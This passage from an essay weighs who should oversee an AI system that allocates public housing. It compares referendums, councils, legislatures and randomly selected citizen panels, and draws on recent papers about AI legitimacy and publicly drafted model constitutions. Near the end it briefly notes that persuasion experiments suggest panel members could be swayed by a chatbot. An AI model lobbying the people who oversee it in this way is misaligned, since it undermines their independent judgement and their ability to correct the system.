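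The market argument doesn't work for public housing, because a family on the waiting list cannot switch to another allocator. The argument about fear has some support. Landes reports that American communities voted on about 45 data centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones. But those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, which are sensible things for neighbours to vote on.

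The argument for representatives is the strongest of the three. A council can compare costs, hear from experts and amend a proposal, while voters can only accept or reject it. A legislature can also act before any question reaches the public. Senator Sanders's office presents his Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act as a way to hold AI companies to safety promises they have not kept. But the bill is still in committee, and a council that depends on the company's system may be no quicker to restrain it.

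*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a case for established institutions that does not rely on the market. It argues that good results do not give anyone the right to govern by algorithm, and that people accept such power when institutions they already recognise make the rules, explain them in familiar terms and offer a real chance to challenge decisions. A referendum cannot give an individual that chance. If the system wrongly refuses a family a flat, the family needs to appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision.

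*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the constitutions that companies write for their models. Publishing these constitutions makes them transparent but not democratic, so the paper proposes that the public help draft them. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution showed that this is feasible.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. Frazier doubts that Congress has the capacity or the public trust to set such rules. Under his plan, a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of briefing, and choose three model constitutions. Developers, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures could submit constitutions for consideration. A company would have to adopt one of the chosen three to win federal contracts.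 The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

This gives neither the system nor its developer control of the trigger, but it gives considerable power to an agency of the government that buys the models. Companies could also ignore the council by giving up federal contracts. The housing company would not have that option, because the city is its only customer for this system.

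Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both developers and national governments. That independence is appealing but hard to achieve, because someone has to convene the assembly and make companies obey it, and governments are the obvious candidates.

A randomly selected panel could help the city without having the final say. Unlike the city's 700,000 voters, its members would have time to study weekly updates, so they could advise the commissioner on disputed changes and write the neutral information for a vote. But a hundred people are easier to lobby than a city, and the experiments on persuasion give no reason to think panel members would resist a chatbot better than anyone else. So residents would still need their own right to force a vote in case the panel failed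 to object to a change.
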